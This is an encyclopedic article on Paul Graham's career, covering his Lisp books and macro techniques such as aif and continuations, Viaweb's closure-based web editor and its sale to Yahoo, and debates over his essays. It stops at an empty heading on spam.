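# Paul Graham's career: Lisp, Viaweb, essays and Y Combinator

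## Education, Lisp and the book On Lisp

Paul Graham is a British-American programmer, essayist and investor. He was born in Weymouth, England, on November 13, 1964, moved to Pittsburgh with his family in 1968, and later earned degrees at Cornell and Harvard. He wrote two books on the programming language Lisp, published in 1993 and 1996. In the mid-1990s he and a friend, Robert Morris, founded Viaweb, a startup (a new company built to grow fast, usually in technology) whose software let people build online stores. Yahoo bought it in 1998. Graham became widely known for the essays he put on his website from the early 2000s on. In 2005 he co-founded Y Combinator, which gives startups seed funding (their first outside money) in return for equity (a share of ownership). He ran it until 2014.

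Almost everything known about Graham's student years comes from his own accounts, mainly *What I Worked On* (2021), a memoir he published three decades later.

### Cornell, Harvard and the break with AI

Graham went to Cornell to study philosophy, which he had imagined as the study of ultimate truths, but found the courses boring. He turned to artificial intelligence because of a Robert Heinlein novel with an intelligent computer in it and a television documentary in which Terry Winograd demonstrated a program called SHRDLU. The program, which Winograd had written at MIT around 1970, carried out typed English commands about a simulated table of blocks and answered questions about the result. In the mid-1980s, it looked to Graham like the start of a thinking machine that needed only a bigger vocabulary.

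Cornell offered no AI classes, so Graham taught himself. This meant learning Lisp, which was then the usual language of AI research. He recalls that learning Lisp expanded his idea of a program so fast that he needed years to find the new limits. For his undergraduate thesis, he reverse-engineered Winograd's program SHRDLU and wrote his own version.

Graham says he had no major at Cornell, although some biographical entries list it as philosophy. He was in a program that let students take whatever classes they liked and choose the words on their degree. He chose "Artificial Intelligence", and to his dismay Cornell printed the quotation marks too. No university record is at hand to confirm this, but his account is the better answer because it is specific and his abandoned first plan to study philosophy would explain the other entries.

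Graham graduated in 1986 and went to Harvard, the only one of the three graduate schools he applied to that accepted him. During his first year there he concluded that "AI, as practiced at the time, was a hoax." He meant specifically programs that take a sentence such as "the dog is sitting on the chair", translate it into a formal notation designed by a programmer, and add the result to a store of facts. He thought such programs had shown that a small part of English behaves like a formal language, but that teaching them more words would never enable them to handle the rest. In his view, researchers were writing papers about patches to a method that could not work. Today's language models instead learn from enormous quantities of text, and nobody writes out their concepts by hand.

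Graham recorded this memory in 2021, with the benefit of hindsight. But *On Lisp* (Graham, 1993) already calls the link between Lisp and AI "just an accident of history" and lists a text editor, a drafting program and a publishing system that used Lisp for other purposes. So he had separated the two by then, though the book gives no reasons for giving up on AI. He received his master's degree in 1988 and stayed on for a doctorate, but his main interest was now Lisp, and he had begun a book on it while knowing, he says, alarmingly little about it.

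### Programs made of lists

Lisp is a family of programming languages that John McCarthy began around 1960. Its dialects include Common Lisp, the one Graham mostly wrote about, and the smaller Scheme. In all of them, programmers traditionally write programs as lists in parentheses. For example, the list `(+ 2 3)`, from Hinsen (2016), *Scientific notations for the digital era*, means "add 2 and 3". The first element names an operation, and the rest are what it works on. Lists can contain lists, so `(* (+ 2 3) 4)` adds 2 and 3, then multiplies the result by 4.

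Lisp also usually stores data in lists, so a Lisp program can take apart another program, or write a new one, with the same tools it would use to sort a list of names.

A Lisp macro is code that writes other code before the program runs. When the compiler comes to a list whose first element names a macro, it runs the macro on the rest of the list and compiles the resulting list in place of the original. Hinsen describes a macro as a small compiler, since it translates a notation the programmer made up into basic Lisp. C also has macros, but they essentially substitute one stretch of text for another, as Khomtchouk, Weitz and Wahlestedt (2016) point out in *The Machine that Builds Itself*. A Lisp macro works on the structure of the program and can use the whole of Lisp to do so.

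The best-known example in Graham's book is the "anaphoric if", or `aif`, from the chapter *Anaphoric Macros*. An anaphor, in grammar, is a word that refers back to something, like "it" in "get the wrench and put it on the table". Programmers often want to compute something and, if the computation finds an answer, do something with that answer. In Common Lisp the value `nil` means "false" or "nothing there", and any other value counts as true. Normally the programmer has to store the answer under some name, test it, and then use it. With `aif` it is enough to write:

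```
(aif (big-long-calculation)
     (foo it))
```

Here `foo` stands for whatever the programmer wants done. The definition of the macro, with its parameters renamed for legibility, takes three lines:

```
(defmacro aif (test yes &optional no)
  `(let ((it ,test))
     (if it ,yes ,no)))
```

The backquote at the start of the second line opens a template, and each comma marks a slot in it. When the compiler reaches the call above, it gives the macro two pieces of unevaluated code. The list `(big-long-calculation)` goes into the slot for `test` and the list `(foo it)` into the slot for `yes`. The caller supplied nothing for `no`, so that slot gets `nil`. Out comes:

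```
(let ((it (big-long-calculation)))
  (if it (foo it) nil))
```

The compiler then treats this as if the programmer had typed it. When the program runs, `let` performs the calculation once and names the result `it`. If the result isn't `nil`, the program passes it to `foo`.

`aif` can't be an ordinary function because, as the chapter *When to Use Macros* explains, Lisp evaluates all of a function's arguments before the function starts. Lisp would try to evaluate `(foo it)` before `aif` could set up `it`, and the program would stop with an error. Even without that error, Lisp would evaluate both the "yes" branch and the "no" branch every time, while an `if` is meant to run only one.

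The caller can get around this by writing `(lambda (it) (foo it))`, which creates a function without running it, and passing it to another function to call or ignore. But the programmer has to write out the wrapping at every use, and macros are designed to avoid that kind of repetition.

### When two variables share a name

The standard objection to Lisp macros is that the code they write can conflict with the code around it. Graham opens his chapter on this problem, *Variable Capture*, with a macro called `for` that counts from one number to another and runs some code at each step. The first version stores the final number in a variable called `limit`. It might work hundreds of times before someone uses it in code that has its own `limit`. Suppose that variable is set to 5, and the loop is meant to count from 1 to 10 and print every number above `limit`. The program should print 6 through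 10, but it prints nothing and gives no sign of an error, because `limit` inside the loop now refers to the macro's variable, which holds 10. In a worse case, the caller's code adds to `limit` on each pass, which raises the loop's endpoint every time, so the program never stops.

The code around a macro call can also capture a variable that the macro uses. Graham imagines a macro that adds warnings to a global list called `w`. If another programmer calls it inside a function with a parameter also named `w`, the macro adds the warning to that programmer's data instead.

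Graham recommends avoiding the second kind by convention, giving global variables conspicuous names such as `*warnings*`. For the first kind, he recommends `gensym`, a built-in function that creates a new symbol on each call. Lisp keeps a table of the symbols it has read, and a gensym is not in that table, so nothing a person types can match it. The corrected `for` creates a gensym each time it expands and uses it to name the variable that holds the final number. This prevents all collisions of the first kind, provided whoever writes the macro remembers to do it. Graham thought the habit soon became second nature, and he compared Common Lisp's macro facility to a cook's knife, which looks dangerous to a beginner but gives an experienced cook no trouble.

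Scheme's designers preferred not to rely on habit. With "hygienic" macros, the macro expander tracks where each name came from, so a `limit` introduced by the macro and a `limit` typed by the caller are different variables. Graham mentions this only in an endnote to *On Lisp*, where he says that the Scheme standard had suggested no official way to define macros until 1991. The idea was new and needed much more work. Hinsen describes a long development from Scheme's version to Racket, a descendant of Scheme built around defining new languages.

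Strict hygiene would break `aif`, because the macro depends on capture. The `it` in its template has to be the same variable as the `it` the caller wrote, and a strictly hygienic system would separate them. Languages with hygienic macros therefore tend to include a way to bypass hygiene deliberately. *Anaphoric constructs for Dylan*, a small library that credits Graham's chapter, provides `aif` in one such language.

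`aif` can also confuse human readers. Someone who finds `it` in the middle of a program and does not know the macro cannot tell where the name came from, and if one `aif` sits inside another, the inner `it` hides the outer. Graham's defence was that `aif` creates exactly one variable, and that creating it is the only reason anyone would use the macro. That is fair, but it does not help a reader who has never seen `aif`. He was more open about the drawbacks of macros in general. They are harder to debug than functions, and a program cannot pass them around as data. He wrote in an endnote that because each macro may follow its own rules of evaluation, it may have to shorten a program by much more than its own length to be worth using. He advised writing a function wherever one would do.

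### What the book taught, and how Lisp programmers took it

*On Lisp* uses these techniques to argue for what Graham called bottom-up design. Most programmers start from a plan and break it into parts that their language can express. Graham recommends also adding operators to Lisp until it suits the problem, then writing the program in the resulting language. One of his examples is a drawing program with separate functions for moving and scaling objects. Both functions have to find the affected area before the change, find it again afterwards, and redraw everything in between. Graham puts these shared steps into one macro, `with-redraw`, which shortens each function to four lines. A function to rotate or flip objects could use the same macro.

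The later chapters extend the method to embedding whole languages in Lisp. One is a version of Prolog, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the system searches for answers. Another is a parser for English sentences, of a type that Bill Woods had invented and Graham had used in his SHRDLU clone. According to an endnote, the two programs total 217 lines, including supporting code. Graham argued that anyone who wanted to embed Prolog in C might as well begin by writing a Lisp compiler in C. The comparison is his estimate, since he did not write the C version, and his line count excludes the large Lisp system on which the programs run.

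Graham wrote that most of the techniques were common knowledge among Lisp programmers, but many had never been published. Several examples started as Morris's code, and another friend, Richard Draves, had rewritten one of the anaphoric macros in 1985.

Programmers have continued to borrow from the book. In *Let Over Lambda*, a later book on advanced Lisp, Hoyte considers the anaphoric macros among the most interesting in *On Lisp* and builds on them. Cognitect's *On Lisp -> Clojure, Chapter 9* (2008) is part of a series that ports Graham's examples to Clojure, a newer Lisp dialect. Volunteers also produced a Chinese translation of *On Lisp* (2007). The book went out of print, but the text is free to download.

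Opinion on `aif` itself is split. In the comments under a blog post by Marshall (2020), the programmer John Cowan advised against anaphoric macros altogether: "They are obscure and they don't nest." He thought declaring a name before using it was no great burden. Lecture notes in Ontario Tech University's *More Macros and DSLs* teach the technique, but only for cases where the pronoun reads better than a name. Another commenter on Marshall's post noted that Emacs Lisp and Clojure have `if-let`, which does the same job and makes the programmer choose the name. Graham had included a similar macro, `when-bind`, in the chapter *Macros*. These views come from people keen enough on Lisp to write about it, and are little evidence of how often `aif` appears in working programs.

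### Continuations and a five-week dissertation

Graham's embedded Prolog and his parser both depend on continuations, which were also the subject of his doctoral dissertation. Continuations are easiest to explain by starting with closures, which are functions stored together with the variables they need. For example, a function might take the number 5 and return a new function that adds 5 to its input. The new function has to keep the 5 because the function that created it has finished running.

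A continuation stores everything the program still has to do. While Lisp is subtracting 1 from `x` in `(/ (- x 1) 2)`, it still has to divide the answer by 2 and pass the result to whatever is waiting for it. Scheme lets a program save the continuation as a function and call it later. In the chapter *Continuations*, Graham builds a short list of words and saves the continuation as `frozen` just before the last word is added. Calling `frozen` later with a different word produces the whole list with the new ending. If he calls it in the middle of an addition, the addition never happens, because the program has gone back to the earlier computation.

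Continuations are useful for search. A program can save its continuation before trying the first of several options, then call it to go back and try the next if the first leads to a dead end. Prolog searches for answers this way. Common Lisp has closures but no built-in continuations, so Graham wrote macros that give each function a hidden extra parameter, a closure that holds what should happen to the function's result. Programmers who use the macros must follow some awkward rules about how they arrange their code, and Graham conceded that the result might not be fast.

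In April 1990, Graham's adviser, Tom Cheatham, asked whether he could graduate that June. Graham had not written any of his dissertation, but he said yes and wrote it in the roughly five weeks that remained. *The State of a Program and Its Uses* was about applications of continuations, and it reused parts of *On Lisp* where possible. The timetable is Graham's own recollection, and he judged the work "just barely" sufficient. He came to think he should have written about macros and embedded languages instead.

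By then he wanted to be a painter. On a visit to a museum in Pittsburgh in 1988, he had realized that paintings last, whereas any program he wrote would be obsolete within a couple of decades. He spent the summer of 1990 in foundation classes at the Rhode Island School of Design in Providence, then a year at the Accademia di Belle Arti in Florence, where, he says, students and faculty tacitly agreed to leave each other alone. When his money ran low, he took a job at Interleaf, a company whose document software included a dialect of Lisp for customizing it. He calls himself a bad employee, and toward the end he was secretly writing *On Lisp* during work hours. He paid off his college loans with his earnings from the job. He also learned there that cheap, basic products tend to displace expensive ones, a rule he later applied at both his companies.

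He went back to Providence in the fall of 1992, dropped out in 1993 and moved to a rent-controlled apartment in New York. Freelance Lisp work was scarce, so he decided to write a second book, *ANSI Common Lisp*, a general textbook on the standard dialect. He hoped to live frugally on the royalties and paint. One of his paintings is on the book's cover.

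## Viaweb: the software, the business and the sale to Yahoo

In late 1994 Graham was living cheaply in New York and helping in the studio of Idelle Weber, a painter who had taught him at Harvard. He was stretching one of her canvases when he heard a radio item about a rich fund manager not much older than himself. He thought that if he got rich too, he could work on whatever he wanted. Morris, by then a graduate student at Harvard, had shown him the World Wide Web, which looked to him like the quickest way to get rich. This account comes from Graham's memoir, the main source for Viaweb's first months.

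Graham's first idea was to put art galleries online. He wrote software to generate the sites, and Morris wrote programs to resize the images and serve the pages. A few galleries let them make sites for free, but none paid. Then online stores began to appear, and Graham saw that, apart from the order buttons, they were the same as the sites he had been making for galleries. So in the summer of 1995, just after finishing *ANSI Common Lisp*, he and Morris switched to software for building stores. The book included a 120-line program that generated websites. Viaweb's store editor grew from it, as Graham recalled in *Lisp in Web-Based Applications* (2001), the text of a talk. He expanded the program to about 25,000 lines without ever rewriting the whole thing.

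### What happened when a merchant clicked

Graham and Morris first planned to write ordinary desktop software, which in 1995 meant Windows. Neither of them knew how to write Windows programs or wanted to learn. One morning in Morris's apartment, Graham thought of running the program on the server and letting merchants control it by clicking links, so that they would need only a browser. Such software is now called a web app. A couple of days later, on August 12, they had an ugly but working version that could build a whole store through the browser.

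Such a program is difficult to write because each exchange on the web is separate. A browser sends a request, the server returns a page, and the exchange is over. A desktop program that needs the user to pick a color can open a window of colors, wait for the choice and carry on from where it stopped, but a program on a web server has already finished running by the time the user sees the page. In most web software of the time, each link called a separate small program, known as a CGI script, and passed it a few arguments. The script had to reconstruct what the user had been doing from those arguments.

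Viaweb used closures instead. When a merchant logged in, the server started a separate Lisp process for that merchant and loaded all the store's data into memory. The merchant might then open a page of settings that included a color, shown as a small swatch with a "Change" button. While building the page, the process made a closure for each link, which combined the code to run if the merchant clicked the link with the variables that code would need, such as which item the merchant was editing. It stored each closure in a hash table (a table searched by key) and put the key in the link's address.

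Clicking "Change" sent that address back to the server. The process used the key to find the closure and ran it, which produced a page of colors. Each color had its own closure, which contained the code for getting back to the settings. When the merchant picked a color, its closure changed the color and built the settings page again. The program had moved forward to a new page, but the page resembled the old one, so the merchant seemed to have gone back.

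The code for getting back is a continuation, the subject of Graham's dissertation. He later patented this use of it, and Graham's patent, *Method for client-server communications through a minimal interface* (2001), explains the principle with some arithmetic. Here is a version of his example in Scheme, with the names changed:

```
(define (outer x) (+ (double x) 1))
(define (double x) (* x 2))
```

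Given 5, `outer` calls `double`, waits for it to return 10, and adds 1 to get 11. The waiting is what a web program can't do. But the same calculation can be written so that nobody waits:

```
(define (outer x)
  (double x (lambda (y) (+ y 1))))
(define (double x next)
  (next (* x 2)))
```

Now `outer` passes the remaining work, adding 1, to `double` as a function. `double` computes 10 and passes it to that function. The answer is still 11, but `outer` has nothing left to do after calling `double`. In Viaweb, `outer` corresponds to the settings page and `double` to the color page. Viaweb did this with the continuation macros from *On Lisp*.

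While editing, the merchant saw a store that looked exactly like the finished one. When the merchant was done, the editor generated ordinary static pages that linked to other static pages, so shoppers never used the editor.

### What the design made easy, and what it cost

Interleaf had a whole group for releasing software, which seemed to Graham at least as big as the group that wrote it. Viaweb could change the program on its server, and strictly speaking it had no versions. Graham admitted in *Snapshot* (2012) that the founders made up version numbers because the trade press expected them, and used a whole number when they wanted a lot of attention.

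Bugs were also easier to fix because the merchant's data was on Viaweb's machines. When customer support reported a problem in the editor, Graham could load the code into Lisp, log into the merchant's account and reproduce the error. Lisp would stop at the point of failure and let him inspect the program. Sometimes he released a fix while the merchant was still on the phone. Support staff would then suggest logging in again to see whether the problem was still there, which Graham conceded was "a bit sneaky".

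Every page came from a template in RTML, a small language consisting mostly of Lisp macros. Graham named it after Morris's username, rtm. Merchants could edit the templates by cutting and pasting pieces of code on screen, which made syntax errors impossible. Graham had expected web consultants to be the main customers and to use RTML heavily, but they disliked Viaweb, in his view because they preferred products too hard for their clients to use. The merchants who signed up mostly kept the standard templates, and only one in every couple of hundred wrote their own. Graham learned from those merchants' changes what the standard templates lacked.

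A Lisp process with a full copy of the store's data for every logged-in merchant takes far more memory than a script that runs and exits. The closures also existed only in that process, so if it stopped, the links on the merchant's screen would no longer work. Viaweb accepted these drawbacks in exchange for speed, since it never had to read from disk to answer a click. It used no database. According to Graham's *Viaweb FAQ*, investors and analysts criticized the company for keeping its data in plain files on cheap Intel machines, but the founders learned during the sale that Yahoo did the same.

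Server-based software also made its users wait on the network. Crespo, Chang and Bier's *Responsive interaction for a large Web application* (1997) identified poor responsiveness as the common weakness of such programs and attributed it to busy servers and network delays. Viaweb had to host the stores as well as the editor. By June 1998 the stores were getting just over 10 million page views a month, served by six servers in one programmer's office. They heated the office so much that the staff called it the Hot Tub. Graham once calculated that the busiest store, Frederick's of Hollywood, was using about $300 of bandwidth a month, which equaled its entire fee.

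That office belonged to Trevor Blackwell, another Harvard graduate student, who joined after Morris complained in September 1995 that he and Graham had been working for a month and still weren't done. The software had three main parts. Graham wrote the editor, which merchants used to build their sites, Morris wrote the shopping cart, and Blackwell wrote the manager, which kept track of orders and statistics. Morris appeared on the company's website as "John McArtyem". He had avoided publicity since 1988, when he wrote the internet worm, a program that spread itself from computer to computer.

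### Was it the first web app?

In *Beating the Averages* (2001), Graham wrote that Viaweb was, "as far as I know," the first web-based application, though he added that plenty of other people could have been having the same idea. The claim is wrong if a web app is any software that runs on a server and that people use through a browser, because search engines such as WebCrawler were doing that in 1994. It is more plausible if the term covers only programs that do the job of desktop software and let someone create and edit a large piece of work over a long session.

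The known rivals of that kind have slightly later dates. In 1997 Crespo and colleagues at Stanford and Xerox PARC described the second version of their browser-based editor, WebWriter, and already called server-based web applications "traditional". Others were working on the web's lack of memory at about the same time as Graham. Netscape's *Persistent client state in a hypertext transfer protocol based client-server system* is a patent on storing information in the user's browser between requests. Justia, a legal database, dates the application to October 6, 1995, eight weeks after Viaweb's prototype, though Netscape must have done the work before it filed. Iyengar's *Preserving state information in a continuing conversation between a client and server*, a patent on the same problem, dates from June 1996. Viaweb was certainly early and may have been the first full editor of its kind, but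 the only evidence that it was first is Graham's own belief, which he carefully hedged.

His patent, US 6,205,469, does not settle the matter. He applied for it on May 27, 1997, and the patent office granted it on March 20, 2001. It covers a specific method in which the server attaches a function with a continuation to each of several links, sends the links out, and runs the matching function when one comes back. A web app that kept its information in the browser or in a database would fall outside it. The patent passed to Yahoo with the company and has since expired. In a message to a Scheme mailing list, *patent on web continuations*, Orleans (2006) joked that Graham had "accidentally patented" continuations on the web, which is a fair description of the patent's scope.

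### Cheap stores and expensive money

The company's first outside money was $10,000 from Julian Weber, Idelle's husband, who also did the initial legal work and gave business advice. In return he got 10% of the company, and Graham later modeled Y Combinator's deal on this one. Graham needed the money to live on, since he owed more in taxes than he had in the bank. These terms are from Graham's recollection. The accounts attached to Yahoo's *Form 8-K* (1998), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), do not name the buyers of Viaweb's stock, but they list 84,500 shares, roughly 12% of those then in existence, sold for about $8,000 in December 1995. If that entry is Weber's investment, the figures Graham remembers are approximately right.

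Viaweb opened in January 1996 with six stores. It charged $100 a month for a small store and $300 for a big one. Graham had learned a lesson about cheap products from Interleaf and wanted Viaweb to be the Microsoft Word of online stores, but he doesn't claim that the lesson determined the prices. The founders had no idea what businesses paid for software, and $300 a month seemed like a lot to them. The low price annoyed competitors and attracted merchants. To attract more merchants, the founders also built stores for customers by hand, which defeated the purpose of the software but taught them about retail. Graham once had to rescan about 30 pictures of men's shirts after learning that, in a small image, a close-up of the collar sells better than the whole shirt.

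The store counts below are Graham's, and the money comes from the accounts. Auditors checked only the 1997 figures.

| Period | Stores at the end | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 to December 1996 | about 70 | $17,000 | $489,000 |
| 1997 | about 500 | $343,000 | $1,747,000 |
| January to March 1998 | not given | $290,000 | $467,000 |

Revenue of $290,000 in a quarter is about $97,000 a month, which is consistent with somewhat more than 500 stores paying between $100 and $300 each. By June 1998 Viaweb had more than 1,000 clients and 21 full-time employees, according to Yahoo's press release announcing the purchase (1998). The clients included Rolling Stone magazine and NASA's Kennedy Space Center.

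Despite this growth, Viaweb still depended on its investors, because its costs grew too. Graham hired a lot of people, partly because the investors wanted him to and partly because a company with only a few employees would have looked amateurish at the time. He now thinks this was a mistake, and that a smaller staff would soon have made the company profitable. According to its accounts, Viaweb spent $863,000 on sales and marketing in 1997, compared with $321,000 on research and development. Its public relations firm alone cost $16,000 a month.

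Graham writes that Viaweb was at the mercy of investors for its entire life, and the company's accounts support this. At the end of 1997 Viaweb had $14,000 in cash and owed a bank $926,000 at 11% interest. The loan was secured by all the company's assets, and some of the stockholders had guaranteed it personally. In February 1998 stockholders paid off the bank and became the company's lenders. In April a group of stockholders and a private investor lent another $1.5 million, but Viaweb had to use $1,328,000 of it to settle debt to stockholders, which left little new money. Certain stockholders also had approval rights over major decisions, including a sale of the company.

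The accounts are harder to reconcile with Graham's statements that Viaweb was roughly breaking even when Yahoo bought it or, in another passage of the memoir, profitable. In the first three months of 1998 it lost $1.61 for every dollar of revenue. Revenue was more than eight times that of a year earlier, so the company might have been close to breaking even by the sale in June, but there are no accounts for the months after March. His estimate that Viaweb spent about $2 million in total fits the accounts better. Operating expenses up to March 1998 came to $3.1 million, but customers' payments covered part of that and some bills were still unpaid, so the company had used about $2.1 million in cash.

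### What Yahoo paid

Yahoo signed the agreement to buy Viaweb on June 4, 1998, announced it on June 8 and completed the purchase on June 10. The published prices look inconsistent, mainly because they include different things.

According to the press release, Yahoo would issue about 455,000 shares, worth approximately $49 million, for all of Viaweb's shares, options and warrants. At the closing, Viaweb's stockholders received 393,591 Yahoo shares and holders of Viaweb options received options on another 61,126, for a total of 454,717. Yahoo split its stock two for one in August, so its *Form 10-Q/A*, an amended report for the second quarter, lists 787,182 shares and options on 122,252. After another split, Yahoo reported 1,574,364 shares, which is four times the original number only because of the two splits.

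For accounting purposes, the price was $48,559,000, made up of $46,809,000 in stock and options and $1,750,000 in expenses. Some accounts of the sale give $49.6 million, which matches neither this figure nor the one in the announcement. Viaweb was incorporated in Delaware on August 30, 1995. The press release dates its founding to July 1995, probably because the founders were already working together by then. Some accounts date it to 1996, which is when Viaweb opened for business.

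The remaining discrepancy concerns a write-off. Yahoo had expected to charge about $45 million, nearly the whole price, against its profits at once, because it considered most of what it was buying to be unfinished research with no other use. Accounting rules at the time allowed this, and it appealed to buyers because the cost would not reduce profits in later years. Yahoo first recorded a charge of $44.1 million. After discussions with the SEC's staff, it cut the charge to $15.0 million and spread most of the rest over the following three to seven years, which reduced its reported loss for the quarter from $36.0 million to $7.5 million. Yahoo maintained that its original treatment had been proper, but accepted the staff's view. The change did not affect what Viaweb's owners received.

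The unfinished research included work on supporting more users and more servers, which suggests that Viaweb's design was coming under strain as the number of stores grew. Yahoo renamed the product Yahoo! Store and had built a shopping service around it by the end of the year (Yahoo, *Form 10-K*, 1999).

### A year at Yahoo

The sale was mostly a relief for Graham. Viaweb had seemed close to failing every few months, and he was still living like a graduate student. He bought a yellow Volkswagen GTI and moved to California to work for Yahoo.

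Graham calls the year that followed probably the least productive of his life. He tried to keep programming until three in the morning, as he had in Cambridge, but he was exhausted, and Yahoo's rows of cubicles in Santa Clara soon reminded him of Interleaf. He had thought Yahoo's stock was so overvalued that his options would never be worth anything, but it rose fivefold in a year. He stayed until the first block of options vested and left in the summer of 1999, when he estimates that staying would have earned him about $2 million a month. He told his boss that he was quitting to paint and described the pictures he had in mind. His boss asked a lot of questions, and Graham was touched by the interest. He later realized that his boss had thought he was lying and was trying to find out whether he was about to start another company and take Yahoo employees with him.

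## Essays, Hackers & Painters and two new Lisp dialects

On March 25, 2001, less than two years after he left Yahoo to paint, Graham gave a talk at a Lisp developers' conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about how Viaweb had used the language. By April 12 he had turned it into a draft article, "Beating the Averages". He put it on paulgraham.com, a site he had made years earlier with Viaweb and never used for anything. On May 1 a user called kovi linked to it on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, in *Using Lisp to beat your Competition* (2001). Graham recalls that the article got 30,000 page views in one day.

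This made Graham realize that anyone could publish essays on the web, whereas print editors mostly wanted a few established thinkers or specialists writing about their specialties. Publishing online had been possible since 1993, but he took eight years to notice, even though he had spent much of that time building software for the web. He thought there must be many essays that nobody had written because there was nowhere to publish them, and he decided to write some. He also read the comments on Slashdot and found many angry people there.

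### Lisp as a secret weapon

Graham starts from the premise that programming languages differ in power. Hardly anyone would write a whole program in machine language, the instructions a processor carries out directly, and Graham thinks the same reasoning applies to higher-level languages. Perl 5, for instance, added closures, and most Perl programmers would call it more powerful than Perl 4. He concludes that, other things being equal, using anything but the most powerful language available is a mistake. He makes exceptions for short throwaway programs, simple number crunching and programs that have to work closely with existing code.

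To explain why most programmers ignore this advice, Graham invents a language of middling power called Blub. A Blub programmer who looks at a weaker language sees what it lacks. When he looks at a stronger one, he sees only a weird language with odd extras, because he thinks in Blub and has never missed them. Graham himself wrote programs in high school in a version of Basic without recursion (the ability of a function to call itself), and it didn't bother him. He concludes that only people who know the most powerful language can see all the differences, and that nobody else's opinion on the matter can be trusted.

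He puts Lisp at the top because of its macros, which are code that writes other code. By his estimate they made up "probably about 20-25%" of the source code of Viaweb's editor. Since it is bad style to write a macro where a function would do, he infers that at least that share of the program did things that other languages can't easily do. Viaweb eventually had twenty to thirty competitors, and he says it could sometimes copy a new feature within a day or two of a rival's press release. He never mentioned Lisp to the press. He also read competitors' job listings to judge which companies to worry about. He considered those that wanted Oracle experience harmless and found those that wanted Perl or Python programmers a bit frightening.

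The macro figure is weaker evidence than Graham needs. It is a rough estimate, and it covers only the editor, since the ordering system and image generator were in C and the back-office manager was mostly in Perl. Graham had also explained in *On Lisp* that a function can often do the same job as a macro if the programmer wraps the arguments by hand at every call. Some of Viaweb's macros probably just saved typing, which is valuable to a tiny company in a hurry but isn't a capability that its rivals lacked.

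Some of the first objections on Slashdot were theoretical. One commenter pointed out that Lisp, C++ and Perl are all Turing-complete, meaning that each can express any computation the others can. That doesn't make them equally powerful, and another reader replied by pasting in Graham's own footnote, which suggests that one language is more powerful than another if it has features that a programmer could get in the other only by writing an interpreter for the first. Anyone can write a subroutine to remove spaces from text if a language has no operator for it, but a library of functions is unlikely to help if the language lacks recursion.

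A better objection in the Slashdot thread was that fans of every language miss something different when they use another, such as strong typing for Java programmers. One commenter who had learned ML after Lisp noticed that most of his Lisp mistakes had been type errors, such as using a piece of text as a number, which ML catches before the program runs. *The Flub Paradox* (2015) also identifies Graham's assumption that languages form a hierarchy. Graham concedes in another footnote that the shape may be a lattice and says a partial order is enough, meaning that some pairs of languages need not be comparable. A partial order is enough for some languages to be better than others, but it doesn't support his conclusion about whose opinion to trust. It need not place one language above all the others, so a Lisp programmer who sees only fussy restrictions in ML may be a Blub programmer too.

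Graham calls the choice of Lisp for Viaweb an experiment that worked, but the experiment involved only one company. In Alarming Development's *The Myth of the Super Programming Language*, Jonathan Edwards argued that such stories reflect a selection effect: very good programmers like unusual languages, and would have been just as productive in ordinary ones. He later admitted that he had probably overstated the science, which is "old and ambiguous", but his objection fits Viaweb well. Graham had written two books on Lisp, and his partners were strong programmers who built their parts of the product mainly in other languages. The company also charged little and built stores for merchants by hand. Lisp very likely helped, since closures solved a problem that the CGI scripts of the time handled badly, but nobody can say how much of Viaweb's success was due to it.

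Edwards added that when the brilliant programmers leave, the people who inherit their system throw it out and rewrite it in a normal language. Yahoo did rewrite the editor in C++ and Perl, and launched the new version in January 2003, though Graham had said in his draft of April 2001 that all the Lisp code was still there. Graham responded in mailing list messages that jjwiseman (2003) reproduced in *New World Record*. He said that the engineers had been afraid to learn Lisp, that they "literally had to write a Lisp interpreter" to translate the program, and that even then they dropped some features that relied on closures. Eli Rosenberg, a subscriber to the list, asked why they hadn't added closures too. Mike, another subscriber, suggested, only half joking, that they might not have understood how to implement closures or why they mattered.

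Graham's account of Yahoo's motives is second-hand, because he had left in 1999, and it is inconsistent. In one message he blames the rewrite entirely on the engineers, and in the next he calls their bosses the driving force. His one piece of evidence came from a friend who had interviewed at Yahoo in about 2000 and heard that it was going to port the editor because it didn't expect to find Lisp programmers. Yahoo needed an interpreter largely because the existing editor generated and compiled Lisp code as it ran, and the page templates were also in Lisp. That shows how hard it is to leave Lisp once a product depends on it. Someone building a new store editor in C++ would not have had the same problem. Yahoo's difficulty with hiring was a real disadvantage of Lisp, even if it affected the buyer and not the startup.

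### Are hackers like painters?

O'Reilly published *Hackers & Painters*, a collection of 15 essays, in 2004. It includes "Beating the Averages" and essays on unpopular schoolchildren, getting rich, and programming language design. In the title essay, from 2003, Graham writes that hackers (his word for good programmers) and painters are among the most alike of all the people he has known, because both are makers. According to Millspaugh's summary in *Things I found interesting in Paul Graham's "Hackers & Painters"*, Graham sees programming as a creative craft, more like painting than accounting.

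Graham thinks a programmer should both decide what to build and work out how, as a painter does, rather than split the work as architects and engineers do. He also thinks that most painters begin with a blurry sketch and gradually refine it, and that programs should grow in the same way. On this view, a programmer discovers what a program should be by writing it, so a language should make changes easy. *On Lisp* describes the same bottom-up method.

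Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who had spent a few years painting full time, attacked Graham's comparison of programmers to painters in *Dabblers and Blowhards* (2005), on his blog Idle Words. Much of the essay is abuse, but it makes two serious arguments. The first is that programming is like engineering because a program has to run and do its job, whereas the only objective constraint on a painter is that the paint should stay on the canvas. The second is that pastry chefs also make things, just as painters and programmers do, and Cegłowski suspected that Graham had chosen painters because painting is glamorous. Coding Horror's *Hackers and Pastry Chefs* took its title from the pastry chef comparison.

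Cegłowski also disputes Graham's claim that oil paint excited fifteenth-century painters because it let them turn the prototype into the finished work. He says painters of that period made a very precise underdrawing and underpainting and covered them with thin glazes of color. He and Graham had learned to paint alla prima, blocking in rough shapes and pushing them around on the canvas, which he says has nothing to do with the fifteenth century. Myers (2005), in *Hackers and Painters Backlash*, was glad to see someone correct the art history, but reported getting equally lost in making art and making code, and added that a chef might feel the same about a recipe.

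More than four years later, a commenter who is evidently Graham replied on Hacker News, the forum Graham had started. Under rams's link to *Paul Graham On Two Kinds of Programmers and Painters* (2009), he wrote that practically everything in the critique was mistaken. He cited Frans Hals, a famous alla prima painter of the early 1600s, against the claim that nobody painted that way until recently. Cegłowski had mocked Graham for jumping from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. Hals is an example from between the two, but he worked more than a century too late to support Graham's statement about the fifteenth. Graham had better evidence in his essay, where he mentions that X-rays of many paintings reveal limbs that the artist moved. His advice to revise a program while writing it doesn't depend on the history of painting.

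### A Plan for Spam

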